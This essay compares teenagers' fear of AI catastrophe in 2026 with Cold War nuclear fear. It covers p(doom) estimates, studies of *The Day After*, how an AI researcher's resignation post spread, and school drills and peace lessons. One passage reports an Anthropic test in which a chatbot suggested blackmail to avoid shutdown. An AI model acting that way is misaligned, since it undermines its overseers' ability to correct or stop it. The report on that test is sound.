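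| MIT | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms | 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | Over 10% |

The MIT threshold is far below extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT says that risks of this size would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. These risks are serious, but a teenager who reads "10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years" will probably not picture a computer failure that causes very large financial losses.

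### Estimates from individual experts

Individual experts disagree even more widely than the surveys suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of over 95 per cent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 80 per cent from Dan Hendrycks, 20 per cent from Bengio, 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton and below 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99 per cent.

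Yudkowsky's main reason is that people would have to get a superintelligent system right on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to fix it. LeCun doubts that the current approach leads to superintelligence at all, and expects engineers to build in goals and limits as they do for other machines. Many researchers shared his doubt about the current approach. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general, human-level ability. That survey came before the rapid progress of 2026, which makes LeCun's doubt harder to sustain but does much less to settle whether people could control a superintelligent system.

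Some of the figures are also estimates of different outcomes. The list gives Paul Christiano's figure as 46 per cent, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in the same period at 20 per cent. A child who hears "46 per cent chance of doom" will almost certainly think it means the chance that most people will die.

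### Why p(doom) is a judgement

A p(doom) can't be checked the way a weather forecast can. Forecasters predict a 10 per cent chance of rain on many days, so anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. There is only one future to compare with a p(doom), and in the worst case nobody would be alive to make the comparison. Hinton told CNN that people who give such figures are offering "just their gut feeling", although he gives one himself.

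During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, some physicists worried that an explosion might set the atmosphere alight. They calculated that the reaction would lose heat faster than it released energy, so the fire could not sustain itself. Experts have no theory that would let them calculate in the same way whether a superintelligent AI would turn on people, so they have to combine guesses about future technology, companies and governments.

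*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that covered nuclear weapons, AI and engineered diseases. The median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6 per cent chance, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 1 per cent. The superforecasters had earned their records on questions that were settled within a few years, so it isn't clear whose figure deserves more trust. Answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. In related work published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, and about one in 15 million when they gave odds.

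Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that p(doom) sounds scientific but isn't backed by data. This is a fair criticism of how people use the number, though it doesn't show that the danger is small. Shendruk herself attaches the date 2030 to Hubinger's estimate, though that date is Jacob Coxon's.

Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written. A teenager who asks three chatbots may come away thinking that everyone agrees on 10 per cent, although human experts do not agree on a figure.

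### Any afternoon, or by 2030

A missile launched from the American Midwest could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and one from a submarine close to the coast could take less than fifteen minutes. War could therefore have begun and destroyed whole cities between lunch and the end of school on any day. Experts who warned of nuclear war usually gave no date, but there were exceptions. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

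Warnings about AI name a period much more often than warnings about nuclear war did. A 13-year-old who heard in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would be about 17 when the decade ended, and still at school. It seems plausible that children find it easier to give up on exams when a threat has a deadline, and harder to ever relax when it has no date. Nobody has tested either idea on children who fear AI.

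A yearly risk has to be converted before it can be compared with a risk over a longer period. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without a disaster is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.605, so the chance of at least one disaster is a little over 39 per cent. Conversely, a 10 per cent chance of disaster over ten years leaves a 0.9 chance of getting through all ten. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.99, so the yearly risk is about 1 per cent, and the risk over the five years between a child's thirteenth and eighteenth birthdays is about 5 per cent.

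"One per cent a year" and "10 per cent in a decade" can describe the same risk, though the second sounds much worse. Taken at face value, the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for rapid progress imply a far lower risk, roughly 0.2 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050, of a disaster that most people would survive.

Either risk can change over time, however. The danger of nuclear war was much greater in October 1962 than in a quiet month of the 1970s. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis carried as much risk as several decades at 1 per cent a year. The danger of losing control of AI would presumably be low until somebody built a system capable of taking control, and then rise sharply.

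The risk may not keep adding up over time, either. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence is impossible to control and a 90 per cent chance that engineers will manage it. The expert is unsure which of these is true, but that uncertainty doesn't create a new risk each year. The total stays at 10 per cent whether one looks ahead twenty years or two hundred. The fifty-year sum, by contrast, adds a new chance of disaster for each year.

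If humanity is alive and well in 2031, many young people may decide that the experts were wrong. But survival would be only weak evidence against someone who had given a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because that person thought survival was much more likely. It would be much stronger evidence against anyone who had been certain of extinction by then.

### Whether somebody has to act

Russell Behr, a 17-year-old in Brooklyn, was not consoled when his mother told him that her generation had lived with nuclear drills. "During the Cold War, people had to act to make things worse," he says in *Climate anxiety is widespread among youth* (Schiffman, 2022). He was talking about climate change, where he thinks the problem is inaction, but people make much the same argument about AI. On this view, someone had to start a nuclear war, while the danger from AI could grow just because companies carry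 on with their work. Bengio says in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI will be smart enough to get through our defences.

Nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, succeeded each day that passed without a launch. A day without an AI disaster may still bring the danger closer, because laboratories keep making their systems more capable.

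But deterrence could also fail by accident. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellite warnings showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and sunlight on clouds turned out to have triggered it. Someone would still have had to order a response, but that person could have believed the war had already begun, so children in 1983 could have faced a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

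The contrast also overstates how far AI develops without anyone deciding that it should. Companies choose every day to spend money on it, and governments choose whether to let them. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some AI disasters would also need a trigger, such as a terrorist using a model to design a virus. The remaining difference is fairly narrow, which is that preventing nuclear war meant stopping people from doing something they had never done on that scale, whereas preventing loss of control over AI may mean getting people to change what they do every working day.

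### Warnings from the people who built it

Atomic scientists could not warn the public before Hiroshima because their work was secret. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once he believed that Germany would not build a bomb, but he said nothing publicly about it at the time. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago urged the US government, in a secret report, not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. After the war atomic scientists could speak freely, and some of them founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which in 1947 put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1984 it stood at three minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's editors, and later a committee, chose the setting by discussion, so the clock is a judgement, as a p(doom) is, but it does not give a probability.

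These scientists had measured what a bomb would do to a city. Predicting an arms race or a war was outside their field, and Snow's certainty turned out to be misplaced. AI developers can't measure the effects of the machine they are warning about, because it doesn't exist yet. However, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that the laboratories use new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on the next ones months ahead. Some of what looks like exaggeration may be a reaction to progress that nobody else has seen.

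The AI laboratories also make money from the technology they warn about, which the Manhattan Project's physicists did not. But some nuclear scientists also kept building. Edward Teller and others went on to develop the hydrogen bomb, arguing that the Soviet Union would otherwise get it first, and AI companies now make the same argument about their rivals. The money and the rivalry are good reasons to give more weight to researchers with nothing to sell, such as Bengio, and to those who gave something up to speak out.

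AI developers can speak about the danger in advance, so young people hear of it while there may still be time to prevent it. They also spend longer not knowing whether the danger is real.

### What an adult can truthfully say

In 1983, an adult could truthfully have told a child that nuclear weapons were real, that a war between the superpowers would be a catastrophe, and that it might never happen. All of this is still true. An adult who promised that such a war couldn't happen, or who said that scientists knew everyone would die, would have been wrong.

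An adult can truthfully tell a child that no AI system has shown it could take control from humanity, and that half of the AI researchers who gave an estimate in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or less. To be honest, the adult would also have to say that some of the people who know the technology best think the danger is much greater, and that no one yet knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe. Promising that AI will never do serious harm would be wrong, because the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thinks that by 2050 AI is more likely than not to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. It would be equally wrong to say that scientists have calculated a one-in-ten chance of extinction, or that the world will end in 2030.

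How to explain this to a child of six or sixteen is a separate question, but if the child asks for a number, the truthful answer is that nobody has been able to measure one, and that the low numbers are as unmeasured as the high ones.

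## Films, news and social media as sources of fear

Edward Hume's sources for the script of *The Day After* included an Office of Technology Assessment report that estimated how many Americans would die in a nuclear war. Few children in 1983 can have read the report, but about 100 million people watched the film on ABC on Sunday 20 November 1983. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's public reception, no television film had ever had a larger audience.

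*The Day After* follows farmers, doctors, students and airmen in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Researchers studied the film more closely than any other source of nuclear fear, partly because they knew the broadcast date in advance and could have questionnaires ready.

### What people expected of The Day After

People on both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to have a powerful effect. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Freeze groups organised viewing parties to recruit members, and one campaigner boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for them. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many people hopeless and did not address how to prevent a nuclear war.

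Psychologists worried most about children. Dorothy Singer of Yale imagined a babysitter turning on the film and letting a 4-year-old crawl into her lap to watch, as The Appendix recounts. Others feared that teenagers would become cynical or numb. The American Psychiatric Association, two associations of doctors who treat children, and ABC itself issued warnings. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff to deal with the film's psychological effects.

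*Educators Issue ‘Parent Advisory’ On Post-Nuclear-War TV Program* (Currence, 1983) reports that the National Education Association issued its first advisory about a television programme, a film about the aftermath of nuclear war. The advisory told parents never to let children watch alone. Educators for Social Responsibility thought the film unsuitable for children under 12 and wanted those aged 12 to 16 to watch only with adults. The American Federation of Teachers, the other large teachers' union, cautioned against children watching at all and said a documentary would have served the country better.

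Schools prepared too. ABC distributed half a million copies of its viewers' guide to schools and community groups, and many local chapters of Educators for Social Responsibility trained teachers to lead discussions afterwards. A memo sent around the New York City schools explained that adults could comfort a child by saying vampires don't exist, but couldn't do the same with nuclear war because the threat was real.

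### What happened to viewers

The expected panic did not happen. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. Thomas Boll asked health facilities about referrals connected with the film, found no effect, and called the warnings exaggerated. Singer replied that there would have been many more problems if nobody had warned parents. Neither could prove the point, because there was no comparable group of families who had watched without a warning. Boll's method would also have missed a child who had nightmares for a week and never saw a doctor. Overpeck found that many newspaper stories opened with distraught viewers, even when the rest of the story described just as many calm ones.

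Daniel, Wolff and Smith measured the immediate effect by giving mood questionnaires to 37 people just before and just after they watched the film. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility also rose. Nineteen of the viewers filled in the questionnaires again three days later, and their average anxiety was 42, slightly lower than their own average before the film.

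That is reassuring, but the other 18 did not return the last questionnaire, and they may have recovered more slowly. The youngest person in the study was 15 and the median age was 32, so it shows very little about children. The rise in anxiety may also have had little to do with nuclear war. Men's scores rose by about 11 points, compared with 14 points for male students in an earlier study after they watched a film about woodworking shop accidents.

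Larger surveys of adults gave conflicting results. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams and colleagues, 1984) reports a nationwide telephone survey of 510 people before the film and 418 after it, all on the evening of the broadcast. Support for a nuclear freeze did not change, nor did opinions on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The only clear change helped President Reagan. The share of people who refused to say whether he or Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 to 58 per cent. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith, Adams and colleagues, 1986) also looked at behaviour, including contact with Congress and counselling services, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement against nuclear weapons.

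Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they had less chance of surviving a nuclear war and were less keen to survive one. They also had less faith that they could help prevent it, yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, describe the overall reaction as depressive. Their 1985 article suggests that few people acted on these feelings in public. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) summarises the article as finding that viewers did not flood the government or the newspapers with protests, though some contacted anti-nuclear groups, mainly for information.

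The timing of the interviews may partly explain why the results conflict. People who answered Adams's survey before the film had already lived through weeks of publicity, so the survey could detect only what the film itself added that evening. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and would have picked up more of the publicity's effect. But a longer gap between interviews also gives other news more time to affect people's answers. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, which could have made anyone more pessimistic.

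### Viewers, non-viewers and how long it lasted

Comparing people who watched the film with people who didn't can hide its effect, because viewers chose to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation that included a study of the film, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it. If the film then made them feel more helpless, their sense of control might have fallen to the same level as that of non-viewers, and the film would have seemed to have no effect.

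The publicity causes a different problem, because newspaper stories and conversations at work may have disturbed viewers and non-viewers alike. The two groups would then look similar even though the event as a whole had upset a lot of people. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found did occur in everyone they surveyed, including people who had not seen the film. Randomly deciding who watched would have dealt with the first problem but not the one caused by publicity.

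Fiske, who reviewed dozens of studies of the film, concluded that its main effect was to make people think about nuclear war more, though this faded after several weeks. Some people also felt more worried or hopeless for at least a couple of weeks. She found no effect on people's belief in their own political influence, but Schofield and Pavelchak's later report conflicts with this, so it remains unclear whether the film reduced viewers' sense of control. She also describes an experiment suggesting that people found the film more upsetting because they had heard it would be, although another study cast doubt on this.

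The film can't have caused the rise in worry that Monitoring the Future had recorded by the spring of 1982, about a year and a half before the broadcast.

### Which children were upset

Joanne Cantor, who studied children's reactions to frightening media at the University of Wisconsin, expected older children to be more upset than younger ones, although most of the advice to parents assumed that younger children were in the greatest danger. She drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how thinking develops. Small children respond mainly to how things look, so an ugly but kind character can terrify them, while older children can grasp an abstract threat, such as the end of a society.

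*Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) describes a random telephone survey of parents with children aged 3 to 18, carried out the night after the broadcast. The survey covered 161 Wisconsin parents and 73 children who had seen the film, according to Viadero's *Scare Tactics* (1996). As Cantor had predicted, children's distress increased with age, though the film had not upset them very much overall. When she asked parents of the younger children whether anything else had upset their children more in recent months, they named *Bambi*, *Charlotte's Web* and the Count, a vampire on *Sesame Street*.

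The 73 children spanned 16 years of age, an average of fewer than five for each year. Parents also decided who could watch, and the 6-year-olds allowed to stay up may have been unusually calm. That alone could have made younger viewers look tougher than they were. But parents often miss what a teenager is feeling, which would have hidden the age difference. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986), in *The Day After*, also found signs that nuclear fears varied with both age and events among 126 pupils in grades two to six, but their data were preliminary.

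The evidence about how long children kept thinking about the film is only anecdotal. Six months later, The New York Times reported on a group of students from the New York and Chicago areas. One, who was about to vote for the first time, thought the film had helped make nuclear weapons a major issue in deciding how to vote. A 12-year-old called the film a flop and said nobody at school had talked about it after the first few days.

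A few children may have stayed frightened for much longer, since average anxiety can return to normal within days even if some children stay afraid for years. In the 1990s Cantor asked 103 college students whether anything on television or in the cinema had scared them as children, and 96 described something that had. Nearly a third of those 96 said the effects had lasted more than a year, and another quarter were still afraid. However, the students were recalling all kinds of programmes and films, and they may have remembered their fear as worse than it was.

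### How Coxon's post spread

Jacob Coxon published his resignation as a seven-post thread on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. The first post had more than 115 million views the next day, according to Axios, and more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. By 13 September it had 169 million, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a technology blog. About nine-tenths of those views came within the first two days. By then national news outlets had also covered the story, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* described him as a well-known AI critic.

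The 169 million views are not comparable with the 100 million people who watched *The Day After*. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views, and some users will have scrolled past the post. Lichtenberg mistakenly treats more than 100 million views as more than 100 million accounts.

Most American teenagers probably did not see the original post. In a 2024 Pew survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, nine in ten used YouTube and about six in ten used TikTok, but only 17 per cent used X. Those who heard the warning more likely got it from a screenshot, a video, a friend or a parent. Details can change as the warning is passed on. The blog's summary, for instance, shortens Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate to "this decade".

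Journalists offered several explanations for the post's success. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support had made it far more explosive. Lichtenberg stressed that the public had already turned against the industry. A majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about higher electricity prices. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, before that backlash, drew 6.1 million views.

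Lichtenberg also suggested an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief, true or false, that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. Chance may have played a part too, if an influential account happened to share the post early. All of these explanations are reasonable, but journalists proposed them after the event, and a handful of resignations isn't enough to choose between them. None of them concerns young people in particular.

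Forlini writes that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do, though she acknowledges that this is a reporter's impression. She objects that Coxon does not say what people are supposed to do about the danger. Gergen made nearly the same complaint about *The Day After*.

### Campaign groups and online creators

Some groups that warn about AI now pay creators who already have large audiences on YouTube and TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen creators. They had to devote 60 per cent of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could include effects on jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has funded 30 projects to develop content about AI safety and says it plans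 to spend $100,000 a month.

Campaigners find paid collaborations attractive because they can reach far more people than the campaigners' own videos. The British group ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had about 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had 200 times as many.

| Post or video | Views |
|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation post | 169 million |
| Drew Spartz's video on an Anthropic experiment | 10 million |
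| Leike's resignation post | 6.1 million |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary | 5.8 million |
| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
| Another paid collaboration with ControlAI | 1.6 million |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation post | about 1 million |
| All ControlAI's own YouTube videos, 2025 and 2026 | about 8,000 |

These figures do not include viewers' ages. SciShow, a science channel, may well have many teenage viewers, but a view could equally come from a parent or a teacher. Not every video predicts extinction. Some are about how fast AI is improving. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us.

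Creators have a reason to choose frightening words. Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a test in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper. He credits the new title with the video's 10 million views. He may be right, but he had no second copy of the video under the old title for comparison.

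### A broadcast and a feed

Families could prepare for *The Day After*. A parent could send a 6-year-old to bed, watch with a 15-year-old, and expect a teacher to discuss it on Monday. The film lasted just over two hours, and ABC followed it with a live debate between Carl Sagan, Henry Kissinger and others. ABC had also cut some of the most disturbing shots, including one of a mother and baby being vaporised, and refused to sell advertising time to an anti-nuclear group during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

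Teenagers can scroll through a social media feed at any hour and for as long as they like, and a parent in the same room may not know what they are watching. Platforms choose videos partly based on what someone has already watched, so a worried teenager who watches one video about extinction may be offered another. Within weeks of the broadcast of *The Day After*, people were thinking less about nuclear war again. If a feed keeps showing a teenager videos about AI catastrophe, the distress could last longer.

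Viewers also knew the film was fiction. Daniel and his co-authors think this is one reason it caused no mass panic like the one they attribute to *The War of the Worlds*, the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Coxon, by contrast, was a real researcher describing what he believed. Cantor's findings suggest that teenagers would find Coxon's warning more upsetting than small children would, because losing control of AI is an abstract danger.

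But the contrast between the two channels is easy to exaggerate. In 1983 weeks of news coverage surrounded the film, and parents could not control when their children saw that coverage. The film also disturbed people who never watched it. In 2026 Coxon's warning was on the national news within a day, so many adults heard it too. A teenager's feed may show sceptics as well as people predicting doom. And if telling people that a film will be upsetting makes it more upsetting, a warning about AI that arrives without notice could sometimes do less harm.

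The idea that social media feeds deepen distress over AI catastrophe is therefore a hypothesis, and experiments on adults support only a small part of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. However, the experiments measured concern, not distress, and reading headlines in a survey is very different from watching videos about AI catastrophe every evening for months.

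Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by asking half of a group of teenagers, chosen at random, to hide videos about AI catastrophe for a month, and asking the whole group each day how afraid they had felt. The teenagers who hid the videos would still hear about AI from friends and the news, as non-viewers heard about *The Day After*, so a small difference between the halves would not prove that the videos were harmless.

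## Lessons, drills and activism, and their effect on the sense of control

American schools were telling children what to do in a nuclear attack three decades before *The Day After*. By the 1980s, some were also teaching pupils how they might help prevent one.

### Duck and cover

Schools began holding atomic drills in the early 1950s, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Pupils dropped under their desks or beside a wall and covered their faces and the backs of their necks. A child outdoors who didn't know where to shelter was supposed to ask the nearest adult. The makers of the government's film about Bert the turtle wanted to warn children without frightening them, according to Pruitt (2019), in *How ‘Duck-and-Cover’ Drills Channeled America’s Cold War Anxiety*. Some teachers tried to do the same. Teachers in Detroit sang songs and played records while the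 children sheltered, and one in Newton, Massachusetts, turned the school's bomb shelter into a "reading den".

The advice to duck under a desk was more sensible than it now looks. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Duck and Cover All Over Again* that in 1951 the Soviet Union had no intercontinental missiles, and its bombs were at most twice as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. A desk could not save a child from a bomb directly overhead, but it might help if the bomb went off some distance away. The advice became much less useful as bombs grew larger.

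Officials also hoped that children would teach their parents by repeating the lessons at home (Gregory, 2019, *Civil Defense is YOUR Job!*). *We Must Be Ready*, a study of teaching materials from the federal government, North Carolina and Michigan, finds that the materials urged children to obey authority and rely on themselves, and presented a nuclear attack as unavoidable. The drills therefore offered children some control over surviving an attack but none over preventing one.

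Evidence of how the drills affected children comes mostly from adults' memories. Wellerstein has met many people who recall the drills with grim humour, and told Pruitt that people also describe having been terrified. But a child who was terrified in 1955 could have been reacting to the news as much as to the drill. The historian Dee Garrison argues that the drills later contributed to anti-nuclear activism among parents and the students themselves. That is plausible, but it would be hard to show without comparing the students with children who had never done a drill.

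Researchers still know little about how school drills affect children. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) found fewer than two dozen studies of how pupils and staff react to these drills, although millions of people take part every year. Only one study had a control group, and it covered 74 students. In another study, undergraduates who remembered doing such a drill at high school were more fearful than those who didn't, but fearful people may be more likely to remember a drill. The same could be true of people who remember nuclear drills from the Cold War.

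### Ten lessons in Burnaby

In the 1980s the argument moved from drills to lessons. Educators for Social Responsibility denied that its lessons turned children into supporters of a nuclear freeze. A spokesman named Wagner told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the group was not trying to impose a curriculum on anybody. But the magazine Commentary reported that the group and the National Education Association had persuaded Oregon and several cities to make nuclear or "peace" education compulsory.

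Schell tested how such lessons affected pupils in Burnaby, a city next to Vancouver. An earlier survey there had found that fear of nuclear war was most common in grade seven, when children are about 12. Six teachers gave their classes ten 40-minute lessons over five weeks. The course began with personal quarrels and ways to handle anger, then covered images of the enemy, the Soviet Union and nuclear war. In the ninth lesson pupils discussed Martin Luther King, and in the tenth they planned something they could do for peace. Schell compared these classes with others of similar size and social background that did not take the course.

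Schell gave both groups questionnaires in October and December, with 199 pupils taking part in the second round. The main analysis covered only 138 of them because some answers were missing or could not be matched. Both groups started with the same average score on a scale of belief that people could prevent nuclear war, but the taught pupils' average then rose while the other group's fell. The percentages in the table for each month include everyone who answered in that month, so the groups are larger in October than in December.

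| Grade-seven study | Taught, October | Taught, December | Not taught, October | Not taught, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for control over preventing war | 9.76 | 11.12 | 9.76 | 8.90 |
| War among three greatest fears | 62.8% | 80.9% | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Peace among three greatest hopes | 44.4% | 60.3% | 30.7% | 24.1% |
| No fear or worry about nuclear war in the past month | 36.1% | 25.0% | 30.8% | 57.9% |
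| Talked about nuclear war at least weekly | 11.4% | 34.5% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

By December the two groups' scores for sense of control differed by 2.2 points, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large difference for ten lessons. Over a third of that gap came from a fall in scores among pupils who had not taken the course, and nobody knows why they fell.

The pupils who took the lessons became slightly more anxious, as measured by a general questionnaire, but stayed within the normal range. Their fear of nuclear war also increased a little, while the other pupils became noticeably less afraid. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November, and the news may have reassured children who were not spending two lessons a week on the subject. The teachers, however, thought their pupils had become less anxious because the children now felt there was something they could do.

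The university half of the study, which compared students on a 13-week psychology course about nuclear war with students on an education course, had a different result. Of the 52 who answered both times, only 28 gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. The psychology students' sense of control did not rise significantly, but the share who had felt afraid at least once a week rose from 7.6 per cent to 53.3 per cent. Schell suggests that the course gave them information but didn't teach them how to change anything. That may be right, but more than half of the class did not answer the second questionnaire, and those who did may have been the most worried to begin with.

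There are other reasons to be cautious about the pupils' results. Teachers had volunteered for the course, and some classes dropped out because parents objected. The analysis treated each pupil as independent, although pupils in the same class shared a teacher and heard the same discussions. With so few classes, one inspiring teacher could account for much of the gain.

### Later trials

Other evaluations found smaller changes or none. The psychologist David London ran a one-day workshop for 72 high-school students after the television film *The Day After*. Schell reports that the students knew more by the end, but their anxiety as a group had not changed significantly. The workshop had no comparison group. Albert (1989), in *Nuclear war anxiety and education*, compared junior-high pupils who had taken a class on nuclear war with others who hadn't. The two groups were similar in optimism,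 hope and feelings of powerlessness, but the pupils who took the class showed slightly fewer signs of pushing the subject out of their minds.

The best-designed trial took place long after the Cold War. In spring 2025 GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, tested its own online materials about nuclear weapons with nine teachers in nine states. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to either use the materials for two to three weeks or have the usual Cold War lessons. Littenberg-Tobias, Jordan and Bukzin (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and Security Policy*, report results for 267 students. Those who used the materials learned much more than the others. They also became more confident that they could speak up about nuclear policy, by about a third of a standard deviation, which would put the average student above roughly 63 per cent of those in the usual lessons.

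The materials included stories of young activists, and students made their own videos, which may explain the gain in confidence. But the students were no more likely than the comparison group to say they planned to get involved in nuclear issues. The report includes no measure of anxiety, so it is unclear whether the gain in confidence came with more fear, as it seems to have for the Burnaby pupils.

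These trials give some evidence that lessons can raise a young person's sense of control, especially if the lessons give pupils something to do. None of them shows that a greater sense of control makes a child less afraid. Before the lessons started in Burnaby, pupils with a greater sense of control were more afraid.

### Frightening people into numbness

Many anti-nuclear campaigners believed that people would act once they understood how terrible a nuclear war would be. The paediatrician Helen Caldicott toured the United States describing what a bomb would do to each town she spoke in, and insiders called the talk the "bombing run". Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued in *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that this approach was backfiring.

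Sandman and Valenti thought most Americans already knew the danger and had escaped from their fear into what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called "psychic numbing", in which the effort not to feel leaves little energy for anything else. They expected more frightening facts only to deepen this numbness. They recommended anger, love, hope and action instead, and said the first action should be easy, public and likely to achieve something. A person who signs a petition, for example, often becomes more willing to read the leaflet that comes with it.

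Sandman and Valenti's evidence for numbness was weak, as they partly admitted. In a 1953 experiment, a mild talk about brushing teeth had worked better on ninth graders than a frightening one. But by the 1980s, two reviews had concluded that scarier messages were usually more persuasive. Sandman and Valenti replied that those studies dealt with people who weren't very frightened to start with, and that almost nobody had studied people who were. They called their view a "wager". It is also hard to disprove, like the theory of denial that Robert Coles criticised.

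Fiske gave a simpler explanation, that most adults did nothing because they thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely and did not believe they could prevent it. Most people do very little about any political issue beyond voting, so there may have been no hidden terror behind their inaction. Activists, by contrast, thought about nuclear war often and believed citizens could prevent it, and in some studies they were also more worried than other people. A second survey in Toronto, of 1,020 students, similarly found that those who felt afraid every day were more likely than their classmates to have done something to prevent a war and to feel they had some control over it.

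The university students in Burnaby became more afraid without gaining any sense of control, so they are a useful test of the theory that such fear makes people go numb. The share who had talked to friends or family about the subject at least to some extent rose from about 51 to 72 per cent, whereas numb students would be expected to avoid it. Coursework probably prompted some of those conversations, and one class can't settle the matter.

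The evidence supports the practical advice better than the theory behind it. One of the reviews that Sandman and Valenti cite found that people are more inclined to act on a solution they believe will work, however frightened they are. Fiske also concluded that campaigners should pair frightening messages with something an ordinary person can do. A warning without advice may leave people inactive simply because they don't know what to do.

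### Whether activism makes young people hopeful

Raundalen and Finnoy classed about one in eight of the Norwegian and Swedish pupils they surveyed as having "active hope", meaning they were optimistic and could explain why. Typically, these pupils or their parents had taken part in work against nuclear weapons or for poorer countries. Many of them mentioned the United Nations, the Red Cross or Save the Children. The researchers suggested that taking part in such work could relieve fear. They carried out the survey with Norwegian Save the Children, which had an interest in that conclusion.

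Activism and hope could be linked because hopeful people are more likely to join a campaign, since few people give time to something they consider useless. Friends, family income and an interest in politics could also encourage both. The results for parents are slightly stronger evidence that activism itself increases hope, because children don't choose to have activist parents, so their own hopefulness can't be the reason for the activism. But they may inherit a cheerful temperament from those parents, or grow up in a family that feels secure.

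Most of the 270 Wisconsin students described in Rudoy's *A Legacy of Insecurity, a Reservoir of Hope* had confidence in political activism, but those who felt most threatened by nuclear war were more sceptical of it. In the Toronto survey, the most frightened students were the most active, but the two studies measured different things. The Toronto researchers asked how often students felt afraid, while the Wisconsin measure of threat included the belief that a war was probable and that nobody would survive it, which gives students less reason to protest.

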